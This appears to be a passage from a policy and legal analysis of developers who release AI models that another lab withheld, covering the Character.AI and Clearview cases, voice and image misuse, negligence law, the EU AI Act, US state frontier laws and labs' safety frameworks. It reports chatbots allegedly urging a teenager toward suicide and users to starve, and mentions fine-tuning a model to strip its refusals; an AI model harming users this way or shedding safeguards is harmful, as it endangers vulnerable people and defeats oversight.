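Garcia's claims against Google tested whether a First lab can be liable for a product it had refused to release. Conway held that Google would not be liable as a supplier merely because Character.AI used technology that Google had made public and that was similar to LaMDA, which is reassuring for labs that publish their methods. But Garcia also alleged that the original model was invented and first built at Google, that Google had contributed its own AI technology, and that Character.AI could not have run without Google's chips. If those allegations were true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component.

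She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped the company do wrong, which requires showing that Google actually knew, not just that it should have known. Google's internal reports had allegedly revealed defects in LaMDA, and Conway held that this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. She distinguished Google's help from ordinary services open to the general public because Google had allegedly adapted its computing services to the company's needs.

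A cautious lab's safety research could therefore become evidence against it. Its lawyers might conclude that the lab should stop investigating its models or writing down what it finds. But the research hurt Google's case only when combined with the help Garcia said Google had given Character.AI. If Google had refused to release LaMDA and then had nothing to do with Character.AI, the same research would mainly have shown that its refusal was careful.

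Google rejected the allegations. A spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. The companies had close business ties by August 2024, when Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a product that was developed inside Google, spun out and then partly brought back. The deal came after Setzer's death and could not have contributed to it, but it rewarded the founders for a business built on a kind of product that Google had declined to launch.

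### The settlement and the limits on under-18s

No court decided whether Garcia's account was true. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not public, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings. Companies can settle for reasons such as legal costs and bad publicity, so the settlement neither proves nor disproves Garcia's account.

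By then the company had changed the product. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by 25 November and introduce a new age-checking system. Until then it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025). The ban took effect 13 months after Garcia sued and nearly 21 months after her son died. The company could have restricted its product at any point in that time, so its delay is harder to defend than a publisher's failure to recall weights.

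Even a justified withdrawal can hurt people. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers who had become attached to the characters might harm themselves after losing them, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company said it had consulted experts in teenage online safety, reduced the hours in stages and given users lists of mental health resources. That was a reasonable way to withdraw the product, but withdrawing it safely would have been easier before so many teenagers were using it.

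Later allegations cast doubt on how well the company had used its control. Kentucky's attorney general sued in January 2026 and published the full complaint in October. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a syndicated news report, describes an email that a user allegedly sent to the company's help centre in March 2025, reporting that a chatbot had urged them to kill themselves. If the email is genuine, the company was warned directly eight months before the ban. The other chats in the complaint are weaker evidence of what ordinary users saw because their circumstances are unclear.

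Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked that any sale of the business protect children and private conversations. They noted that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that their filing was not a lawsuit and that they reserved the right to object later. The attorneys general put the number of users at more than 20 million a month.

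The bankruptcy also creates a duty for the seller to make its safeguards a condition of the sale, because the buyer takes over both the power to protect customers and everything those customers have told the chatbots. A buyer that removed the safeguards would itself be a Later developer, with far more warning than Character.AI's founders had.

Garcia alleged a harm much like the one Google's staff had feared. They worried that people would read too much into a chatbot's words, and she said her son had believed a character was real. The staff had identified the weakness in the product that a careful seller would have examined first, especially before offering it to 12-year-olds, though they did not specifically predict a teenager's suicide.

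### Face search and Clearview AI

Google had withheld face search a decade earlier. In 2011 its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built the technology but held it back because people could use it "in a very bad way". Facebook built something similar. Kashmir Hill, a reporter for The New York Times, described in *The Technology Facebook and Google Didn't Dare Release* (2023) how a Facebook engineer demonstrated it in 2017 with a phone strapped to the brim of his cap. The phone recognised people in the room and spoke their names. Facebook never released it, though the company had for years used face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photographs.

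Hill had revealed in January 2020 that a small New York company, Clearview AI, was selling such a service. Her article *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* reported that Clearview had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites. A customer uploaded a picture of a stranger and received matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from. The company said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the service in the previous year.

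Clearview could choose its customers, and it defended its choice by saying that the police use face search to catch criminals. Hill later reported that it had also let investors and their friends try the app. One of them, the billionaire John Catsimatidis, used it in a restaurant to identify his daughter's date. This was a mild example of what people had feared, that private individuals would look up strangers out of curiosity.

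The company also had continuing control over its service, as Hill found when she asked police officers to run her photograph. Clearview called some of them to ask whether they were talking to the media. For a time, searches for her face returned nothing, which the company's founder, Hoan Ton-That, called a software bug. Clearview could evidently monitor individual searches, so it could also have looked for officers who were searching for former partners or political opponents.

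Ton-That had less warning than Character.AI's founders. He had not worked on Google's system, and Facebook's was secret. But Schmidt's comment was public, and the danger of identifying strangers is obvious without it. The company already had hundreds of customers when Hill asked Ton-That what it would mean to bring such a power into the world. He replied, "I have to think about that," and then said he believed police work was the best use of the technology.

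The service has had benefits. Hill reported that the Indiana State Police solved a shooting within 20 minutes of using the app, by identifying a man whose picture was not in any government database. Investigators have also used it to identify children in images of sexual abuse. But it has contributed to serious mistakes. In November 2022, after a Clearview search pointed to Randal Quran Reid, police in Georgia arrested him for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The officers who relied on the match share the blame, because they should have treated the resemblance only as a lead.

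Regulators objected that Clearview had collected, without asking, the faces of billions of people, most of whom would never be suspects. This objection was more basic than concern about misuse by customers.

| Regulator | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's federal and provincial privacy commissioners | February 2021 | Found that the service was illegal mass surveillance |
| Australia | November 2021 | Ordered Clearview to stop collecting images and delete those it had |
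| Italy | March 2022 | Fined it €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Fined it about £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | Fined it €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | Fined it €20 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | Fined it €30.5 million |

The fines had little visible effect. Those in the European Union came to almost €96 million, including €5.2 million that France added in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying. Clearview, which has no offices in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator two years later and sent the case back. Australia's regulator decided in August 2024 not to pursue the company further. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in October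 2025, arguing that Clearview had ignored the European authorities.

American lawsuits changed more, because American courts could enforce their rulings against the company. In May 2022 Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States, a limit it could have adopted from the beginning. In March 2025 a judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million. This is awkward because the victims will receive more if the business does well.

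### Images, voices and the safeguards that sellers added

Developers of image and voice generators said fairly precisely what they feared.

| System | First launch | Dangers the developer named |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator | April 2022, for invited users | Explicit images, harassment and deception |
| Imagen, Google's image generator | May 2022, as a paper with samples | Misuse, and prejudice learned from web data |
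| VALL-E, Microsoft's voice cloner | January 2023, as a paper with samples | Impersonation, and fooling voice identification |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice cloner | March 2024, for a small group of partners | Impersonation, especially in an election year |

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator comparable to these, in August 2022, four months after OpenAI described the dangers of DALL-E 2. The download included a filter for explicit images, but users could switch it off by editing the code. Stability's licence prohibited various harmful uses, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that it was up to users whether they behaved ethically and legally. The company also sold access to the model through its own website, where customers could not remove the filter, but anyone who wanted to avoid it could download the model for free.

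OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone that September, with filters on both requests and results. By then, the two models were about equally available to illustrators with legitimate uses, but the filters made DALL-E 2 less useful to someone who wanted to make sexual images of a real person.

Researchers have measured some of the serious misuse that followed. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation also found that offenders favoured open models such as Stable Diffusion, which they could run on their own computers without anyone watching.

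Adults were targets too. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable versions of open image generators, each adapted to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the versions depicted women. These figures don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual, but they suggest that OpenAI was right to list explicit images and harassment among its fears.

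Stability removed most explicit pictures from the training data for its next version, released in November 2022. Some users complained that the new model was worse and kept using the old one. A company that only sold access to its model could have moved all its customers to the safer version, but Stability couldn't because it had already let people download the old one.

A company that offers a model only as a service may still be careless with it. In January 2026 Elon Musk restricted the image tools of his company's chatbot, Grok, after what Nolan called a wave of non-consensual deepfakes of women and children. The company could have prevented those images because it still controlled the tools, but it acted only after the harm was public.

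Commercial voice cloning developed in much the same way. The start-up ElevenLabs opened its service to the public in January 2023, the same month Microsoft published its paper on VALL-E. Within about a week, Vice reported that users of the forum 4chan were making clips of celebrities' voices reading hateful messages. ElevenLabs responded by restricting cloning to paying customers, who are easier to trace, and later offered a tool to check whether a clip came from its software.

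These measures did not prevent a more damaging case a year later. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Microsoft had named this kind of impersonation as a danger. The magician who made the recording told NBC News it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Investigators traced the recording to ElevenLabs' software, and the company reportedly suspended the account. American regulators fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had ordered the calls, $6 million.

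ElevenLabs then began blocking imitations of some politicians. This helps voters, but not a family whose daughter's voice a fraudster has copied from a video. In March 2025 the American magazine Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning companies. At four of them, including ElevenLabs, its testers could clone a voice from a public recording by little more than ticking a box to say they had permission. By then sellers had seen more than two years of misuse, so ignorance could not explain these weak checks.

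### Protecting a reputation, and serving users

Sellers often say that the larger companies were protecting their reputations rather than the public. Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. Google's later behaviour gives this some support. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a serious competitor, Google released its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. Facebook also had a financial reason to be careful with facial recognition, because it had agreed to pay $650 million over its photo-tagging system.

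However, a company can protect its reputation and the public at the same time. A chatbot that hurt a child would have embarrassed Google because people would have blamed the company, with some justice. When Google released Bard, it initially restricted the chatbot to adults. Character.AI could have copied that precaution in 2023, whatever it thought of Google's motives.

If large companies are careful because they have a reputation to lose, a new company with no reputation has less reason to be careful. It may also have less money to compensate anyone it injures, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how quickly even a popular business can run short of money. A small seller therefore needs to rely more on deliberate checks, such as outside testing and insurance, than a company that would lose business over its mistakes.

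The better defence is that users benefited. Millions of people chose to talk to Character.AI's chatbots, and some of them presumably found company or enjoyment that Google, in its caution, would have denied them. But popularity is poor evidence of benefit when one complaint is that users can't stop. It also matters who bears the risk. Adult users of a chatbot mostly take the risk themselves, which is a good reason to let them decide, but that reason doesn't apply to 12-year-olds. Clearview's customers, including police officers, benefited from the faces of people who had never heard of the company, and the customers' satisfaction can't stand in for those people's consent.

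Voice cloning shows that a seller can often keep the benefit and remove much of the risk. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress who was losing her speech to a brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives using a copy of her old voice made with ElevenLabs' software. A clone like hers requires one person's consent, usually the customer's. Two of the six companies that Consumer Reports tested made cloning without consent harder. One of them, Descript, required the speaker to record a statement of permission. This check takes most customers a minute and would stop a fraudster who has only an old video, though someone who can no longer speak would need another way to prove consent.

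## What the law requires of a later developer

A lab's decision to withhold a model places no legal duty on anyone else. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful models require a developer to withhold a model because a competitor did, or to read the competitor's reasons. A later developer can still owe compensation if its model hurts someone, and the competitor's decision to withhold may be important evidence against it. The later developer may also have duties to test its model, document it or report accidents, but whether it does depends mainly on how much computing power it used and how much money it makes.

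New York came closest to a rule that could have forced a later developer to withhold a model. The first version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments she signed the following March removed the prohibition, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In a memorandum that appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

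All three state laws could still affect such a release indirectly, because they require large developers to publish how they approach "industry-consensus best practices". If the industry came to agree that nobody should release models with a certain ability, a large developer would have to explain how it was approaching that practice, but it could still release such a model.

### A claim for negligence

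Suppose a large lab builds a model that can take control of the computers that run boilers in blocks of flats. It withholds the model and publishes a report describing the danger. Eight months later a small company, Tern, starts selling access to an equivalent model. Tern's staff have read the report, but they have added no filter and check only their customers' payment cards. An extortionist uses the model to overheat a boiler, which bursts and scalds a tenant. She sues Tern for negligence.

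She has to prove that Tern owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty and that the breach caused her injury. The details of these requirements vary by country and by American state, and courts have had little chance to apply them to AI models.

Tern never dealt with the tenant, but that usually doesn't matter, because American courts generally expect anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care towards the people it could foreseeably hurt. The judge in the Character.AI case let the claim proceed on similar grounds. One exception is *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because several steps separated the makers from the shootings. Tern is in a weaker position than the gun makers because it dealt directly with the extortionist. A developer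 that had published its weights could more plausibly argue that its connection with him was remote.

The lab's report helps the tenant show that Tern could have foreseen the attack, because she can use it to prove that Tern had been warned. If the lab had warned only of spam, Tern could argue that nobody would have expected a burst boiler. Hearsay rules generally prevent the tenant from using the report to prove that the model was dangerous, so for that she will need test results or an expert witness.

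To decide whether Tern was careless, an American court may compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand set this out as a formula in 1947. Suppose there is a 4% chance that someone will use the unfiltered model to cause $20 million of harm, and that a filter and customer checks would reduce it to 1%. These precautions would reduce the expected harm by $600,000 (3% of $20 million). If they cost $300,000, Tern was negligent under Hand's formula to leave them out.

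Withholding the model would have prevented all $800,000 of expected harm, but if it would also have cost Tern and its honest customers $5 million in lost benefits, Tern would not have had to withhold it under the formula. A court could therefore find Tern negligent without deciding that it should have followed the lab's example. If the possible harm had been $500 million, however, the expected harm would have been $20 million, and withholding would have been justified under the formula.

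The refusal also helps the tenant show that a safer practice was possible. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court found a tugboat owner at fault for the loss of two barges in a storm, because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The argument is weaker if the lab had other reasons to withhold its model, so Tern's lawyers would look for evidence that it had been short of computing power. They would also point to competitors that had sold similar models without trouble.

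Next, the tenant must show that the missing precautions would have prevented the attack. The replaceability argument has some legal force here, because if an equally capable model was already free to download, the extortionist could have used that instead, and the tenant's claim might fail. Showing that a competitor was about to release such a model would help Tern much less, because the boiler burst before the competitor released it.

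She may not know which of two models the extortionist used. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the same man, and he couldn't prove which of them had hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. That rule would help the tenant if she could sue two careless developers, but probably not if there were a dozen and some had been careful. Tern's records might show whether the extortionist used its model, and a court could order the company to hand them over. A developer would have no such records if its model ran on the extortionist's computer, so publishing a model's weights also makes the developer's part in the harm harder to prove.

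Tern will also argue that the extortionist's crime broke the connection between Tern's carelessness and the injury. Courts may accept this argument if the crime was extraordinary, but they usually reject it if the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. The lab had described attacks on boilers, so Tern could hardly call this one extraordinary. The extortionist is also liable, and a landlord who ignored a security update may be too. Many states would divide the damages according to fault. A ban on criminal use in Tern's terms of service would not bind the tenant, who never agreed to them.

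If the extortionist had instead tricked a pensioner out of her savings, she might have found it harder to sue Tern, because American negligence law protects people much less against purely financial loss than against physical injury.

### Sellers and volunteers

The tenant could also claim that Tern sold a defective product. A seller can be liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful. For a design defect, many American courts ask whether the seller could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether it was negligent. The tenant would argue that a model with a filter was the safer design. She would also have to persuade the court that the model is a product, and judges do not always treat software as one.

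These rules apply to businesses that sell or distribute products. A volunteer who trains a similar model at home and posts the weights would normally face only a negligence claim, and even that could be hard to win. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A court might not extend that reasoning to model weights, because a model, unlike a book, can carry out an attack.

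A seller can cover the cost of claims by raising its prices or buying insurance. A volunteer earns nothing from the model, and the fear of a ruinous claim might stop people from sharing harmless work. Those are good reasons for treating sellers and volunteers differently, although a free model can do just as much damage as a paid one. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to a paid service is harder to classify, but it has more in common with a seller.

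The EU makes a similar distinction in its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds a volunteer's free model into its own product, the company can be liable for the model's defects even though the volunteer is exempt.

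Several of the directive's rules would help the tenant. Tern could not reduce what it owed her by pointing out that someone else had contributed to the damage. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult to show after another lab had published a description of it. A manufacturer that still controls its software after the sale can also be liable for failing to supply security updates.

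She would still have to prove that the model was defective, which is uncertain when the model did exactly what a criminal asked. The directive would not help the pensioner, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. A victim would sue under a member state's national version of the directive, which each state has until 9 December 2026 to put into law.

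### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt, mainly on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if developers used more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. This test is only a guide, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computing was used to train it.

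Many later developers will meet that test. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models with that much training. However, a developer that reproduces a withheld model only for research has no such duties until it puts the model on the market.

A provider must give technical documentation to companies that build on its model and, on request, to regulators. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source providers do not have to supply the documentation if they meet conditions on the licence, on making money from the model and on publishing the weights and other information, but they must still follow the copyright and training data rules. None of these duties requires a provider to find out whether its model could help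 someone attack a boiler.

Such duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-source providers of these models lose their exemption from supplying documentation. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, so it could act against an efficient copy.

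Under the guidelines, a developer that modifies someone else's model is likely to become the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that used 10²³ operations, a 300th of the original amount, to remove the model's refusals and train it on examples of attacks would normally not become a provider. A company that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ to improve the model's Portuguese probably would.

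A modifier may not know how much computing the original model took to train, especially if the original developer kept it secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines provide fixed thresholds for such cases. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes, but if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to providers of such models.

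Slaughter and May adds that the test is meant to identify significant changes in a model's capabilities or systemic risk, and that the fraction is only an indicator of such changes. The European Commission could therefore argue that a small modification had made a model much more dangerous. But it has said that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so few modifiers are likely to expect this to happen to them.

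A later developer that publishes a model's weights keeps its duties when other companies build the model into products for the EU, unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They also do not apply to liability law, so a modifier that has no duties as a provider can still be sued by someone it harms.

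### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's figure for general-purpose models. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

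Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to have an independent audit every year. However, the penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model and conceals an incident would break the law, but the state could not fine it under these clauses.

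The table applies the European and American rules to five hypothetical later developers that offer their models in both places. In these examples, the Commission has not designated any of the models.

| Later developer | Computing used | Revenue | EU AI Act | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rival with its own equivalent | 2 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion | Provider, with systemic-risk duties | All the duties, with penalties |
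| Start-up with its own equivalent | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | Provider, with systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, without penalties |
| Efficient replicator | 6 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | Provider, with ordinary duties | None |
| Company fine-tuning an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²³ | $5 million | Normally not a provider | Probably none |
| Distiller retraining an open model that took 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | $5 million | Normally not a provider | None |

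Whether the law covers a company that fine-tunes an open model depends on whose computing it counts. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, counts the computing used for both the original training and any later fine-tuning, so a modified version of a frontier model can also be a frontier model. But the law applies to a developer only if that developer has itself used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of computing. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the laws cover them.

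The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed that an original developer would not count as the developer of a version that an unaffiliated person made, and that this person would count only by meeting the definition independently. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, omits this clause. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which most naturally leads to the same result as in California and New York.

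None of the three final texts mentions distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did, and the National Law Review reports that it covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. An earlier New York State Senate text had set no minimum cost. But the June version applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. It would not have covered a small copier's distilled model, so removing the distillation provision could have affected only large companies.

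All three laws also exclude risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, as long as the source is not another AI model of this kind. A frontier developer can therefore point to a chemistry textbook to show that its model's answers add no catastrophic risk, but not to a competitor's open-weight model. This prevents one way the baseline for marginal risk could keep moving. However, the laws cover only very large harms, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and the scalded tenant's case would fall far below that threshold.

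A first lab has duties even if it never releases its model. A large developer must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries could contain the evidence a later developer most needs, but the state must keep them confidential. The rule against misleading statements also covers first labs, so a lab that exaggerated its model's dangers could break the law unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

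Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream harm. New York and Illinois expressly bar victims from suing under their laws. All three laws preserve people's existing legal rights, though, so the tenant could still bring her negligence claim against Tern. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), proposed to protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A victim of such a harm could then not have won by proving only ordinary carelessness.

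### Whether to close the gap

The state laws reach very few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number at five to eight and claimed that no existing model met the computing threshold. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted a handful of models above the threshold and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws will therefore cover more models each year, but they still won't cover an efficient copy that needs far less computing.

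The case for including such copies is that a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than how much computing went into it. The present rules also disadvantage the careful company, because a large developer has to publish its risk assessments while an unaffiliated replicator can sell a model with much the same abilities without assessing its risks. The replicator also does not have to tell the state if something goes wrong. California's legislature recognised in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

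The legislature left out companies behind the frontier to avoid burdening them. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the legislature narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the computing threshold. It also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

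Before training starts, a developer can estimate whether it will exceed a computing threshold, but it can't know exactly what the model will be able to do. The department has to consider whether developers can tell early on that a law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on ability would make both harder.

Open research is the strongest reason for caution. The students who copied GPT-2 could hardly have written a safety framework or paid for an audit, and their dataset was useful to many other researchers. New York exempts universities in the state when they do academic research, but the exemption does not cover an independent volunteer or a student elsewhere. The European Commission changed its threshold for general-purpose models after a consultation, because some of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and non-profit groups that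 trained them only for research.

A rule aimed at distillation would be particularly clumsy, because it could cover a tiny model that learned school arithmetic from a frontier model's answers but miss a dangerous model that somebody trained independently. It would also be hard to enforce, as the dispute over whether Moonshot copied American models suggests. Some developers may not know that their training data contains another model's answers.

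A better law would cover the release of any model with a specific dangerous ability, whoever made it and however they trained it. Before selling such a model or publishing its weights, a developer would have to run a standard test, such as whether the model can build working attacks on software, and report the result. Students could still train and study models privately, and the government could run the test for developers who can't afford it. Somebody would have to keep the tests up to date, and a volunteer abroad could ignore them, much as Clearview has resisted European fines. But the first lab's warning would have some legal effect, because regulators convinced by its evidence could add a test for the danger it had found.

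## How developers decide when others have withheld or released

The law seldom requires developers to withhold a model, so most decide for themselves. The largest companies have written safety policies that list the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions required for each. Small teams usually have no such policy and nobody whose job is to write one. Both have to decide how much another developer's choice to withhold or release a model should affect their own.

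### What company policies say about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development too. If another company develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it sets three conditions:

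- the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge" that it is making the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version, "we may adjust our requirements", from OpenAI's announcement of the framework. OpenAI gave the conditions in the next sentence of that announcement. The framework may soon change. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach.

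The clause in OpenAI's framework applies when a competitor is less careful than OpenAI. The framework has no clause for a more careful competitor, so it does not require OpenAI to find out why if Anthropic withholds a model.

Anthropic's policy covers careful competitors only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. That commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic (2026) replaced it on 24 February with a policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

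Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. This delay ends if Anthropic stops believing it has that lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay its model until it can. In an April revision, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other situations, but did not promise to.

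These promises cover only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", a term the policy ties to the automation of research. One test is whether the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Skill at breaking into computers would not by itself qualify a model, so the policy would not require Anthropic to wait if a competitor withheld a model like Claude Mythos.

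Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers competitors' models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable "and have few mitigations", it writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage has no conditions like OpenAI's about public notice or staying ahead of the competitor. Google DeepMind may also accept its level of protection against weight theft if that level matches what others apply to similar models, or if the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

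In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "more rigorous" version of the company's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta's original *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) had reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model can't uniquely enable something that a competitor's public model also makes possible, so a careless release elsewhere could have relaxed Meta's rule without any change to its wording. Two days before the revision, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who said Meta wanted to be sure that open versions of its new models would not add new levels of safety risk, which is also a comparison with what others have already released.

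### How the policies can weaken each other

Suppose two companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and each underestimates the other's rate by 5 percentage points. The first company thinks its competitor blocks 90%, so it relaxes its own filter to 91% and believes it is still the more careful of the two. The second company then thinks the first blocks 86% and relaxes its own filter to 87%. Each company sets its filter four points below the other's, although neither means to be the less careful one.

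OpenAI's conditions should prevent most of this. A company that has to confirm the facts and announce the change will make fewer mistakes, and others can correct the ones it makes. The requirement not to increase overall risk "meaningfully" protects less, because a company could regard every four-point step as too small to matter.

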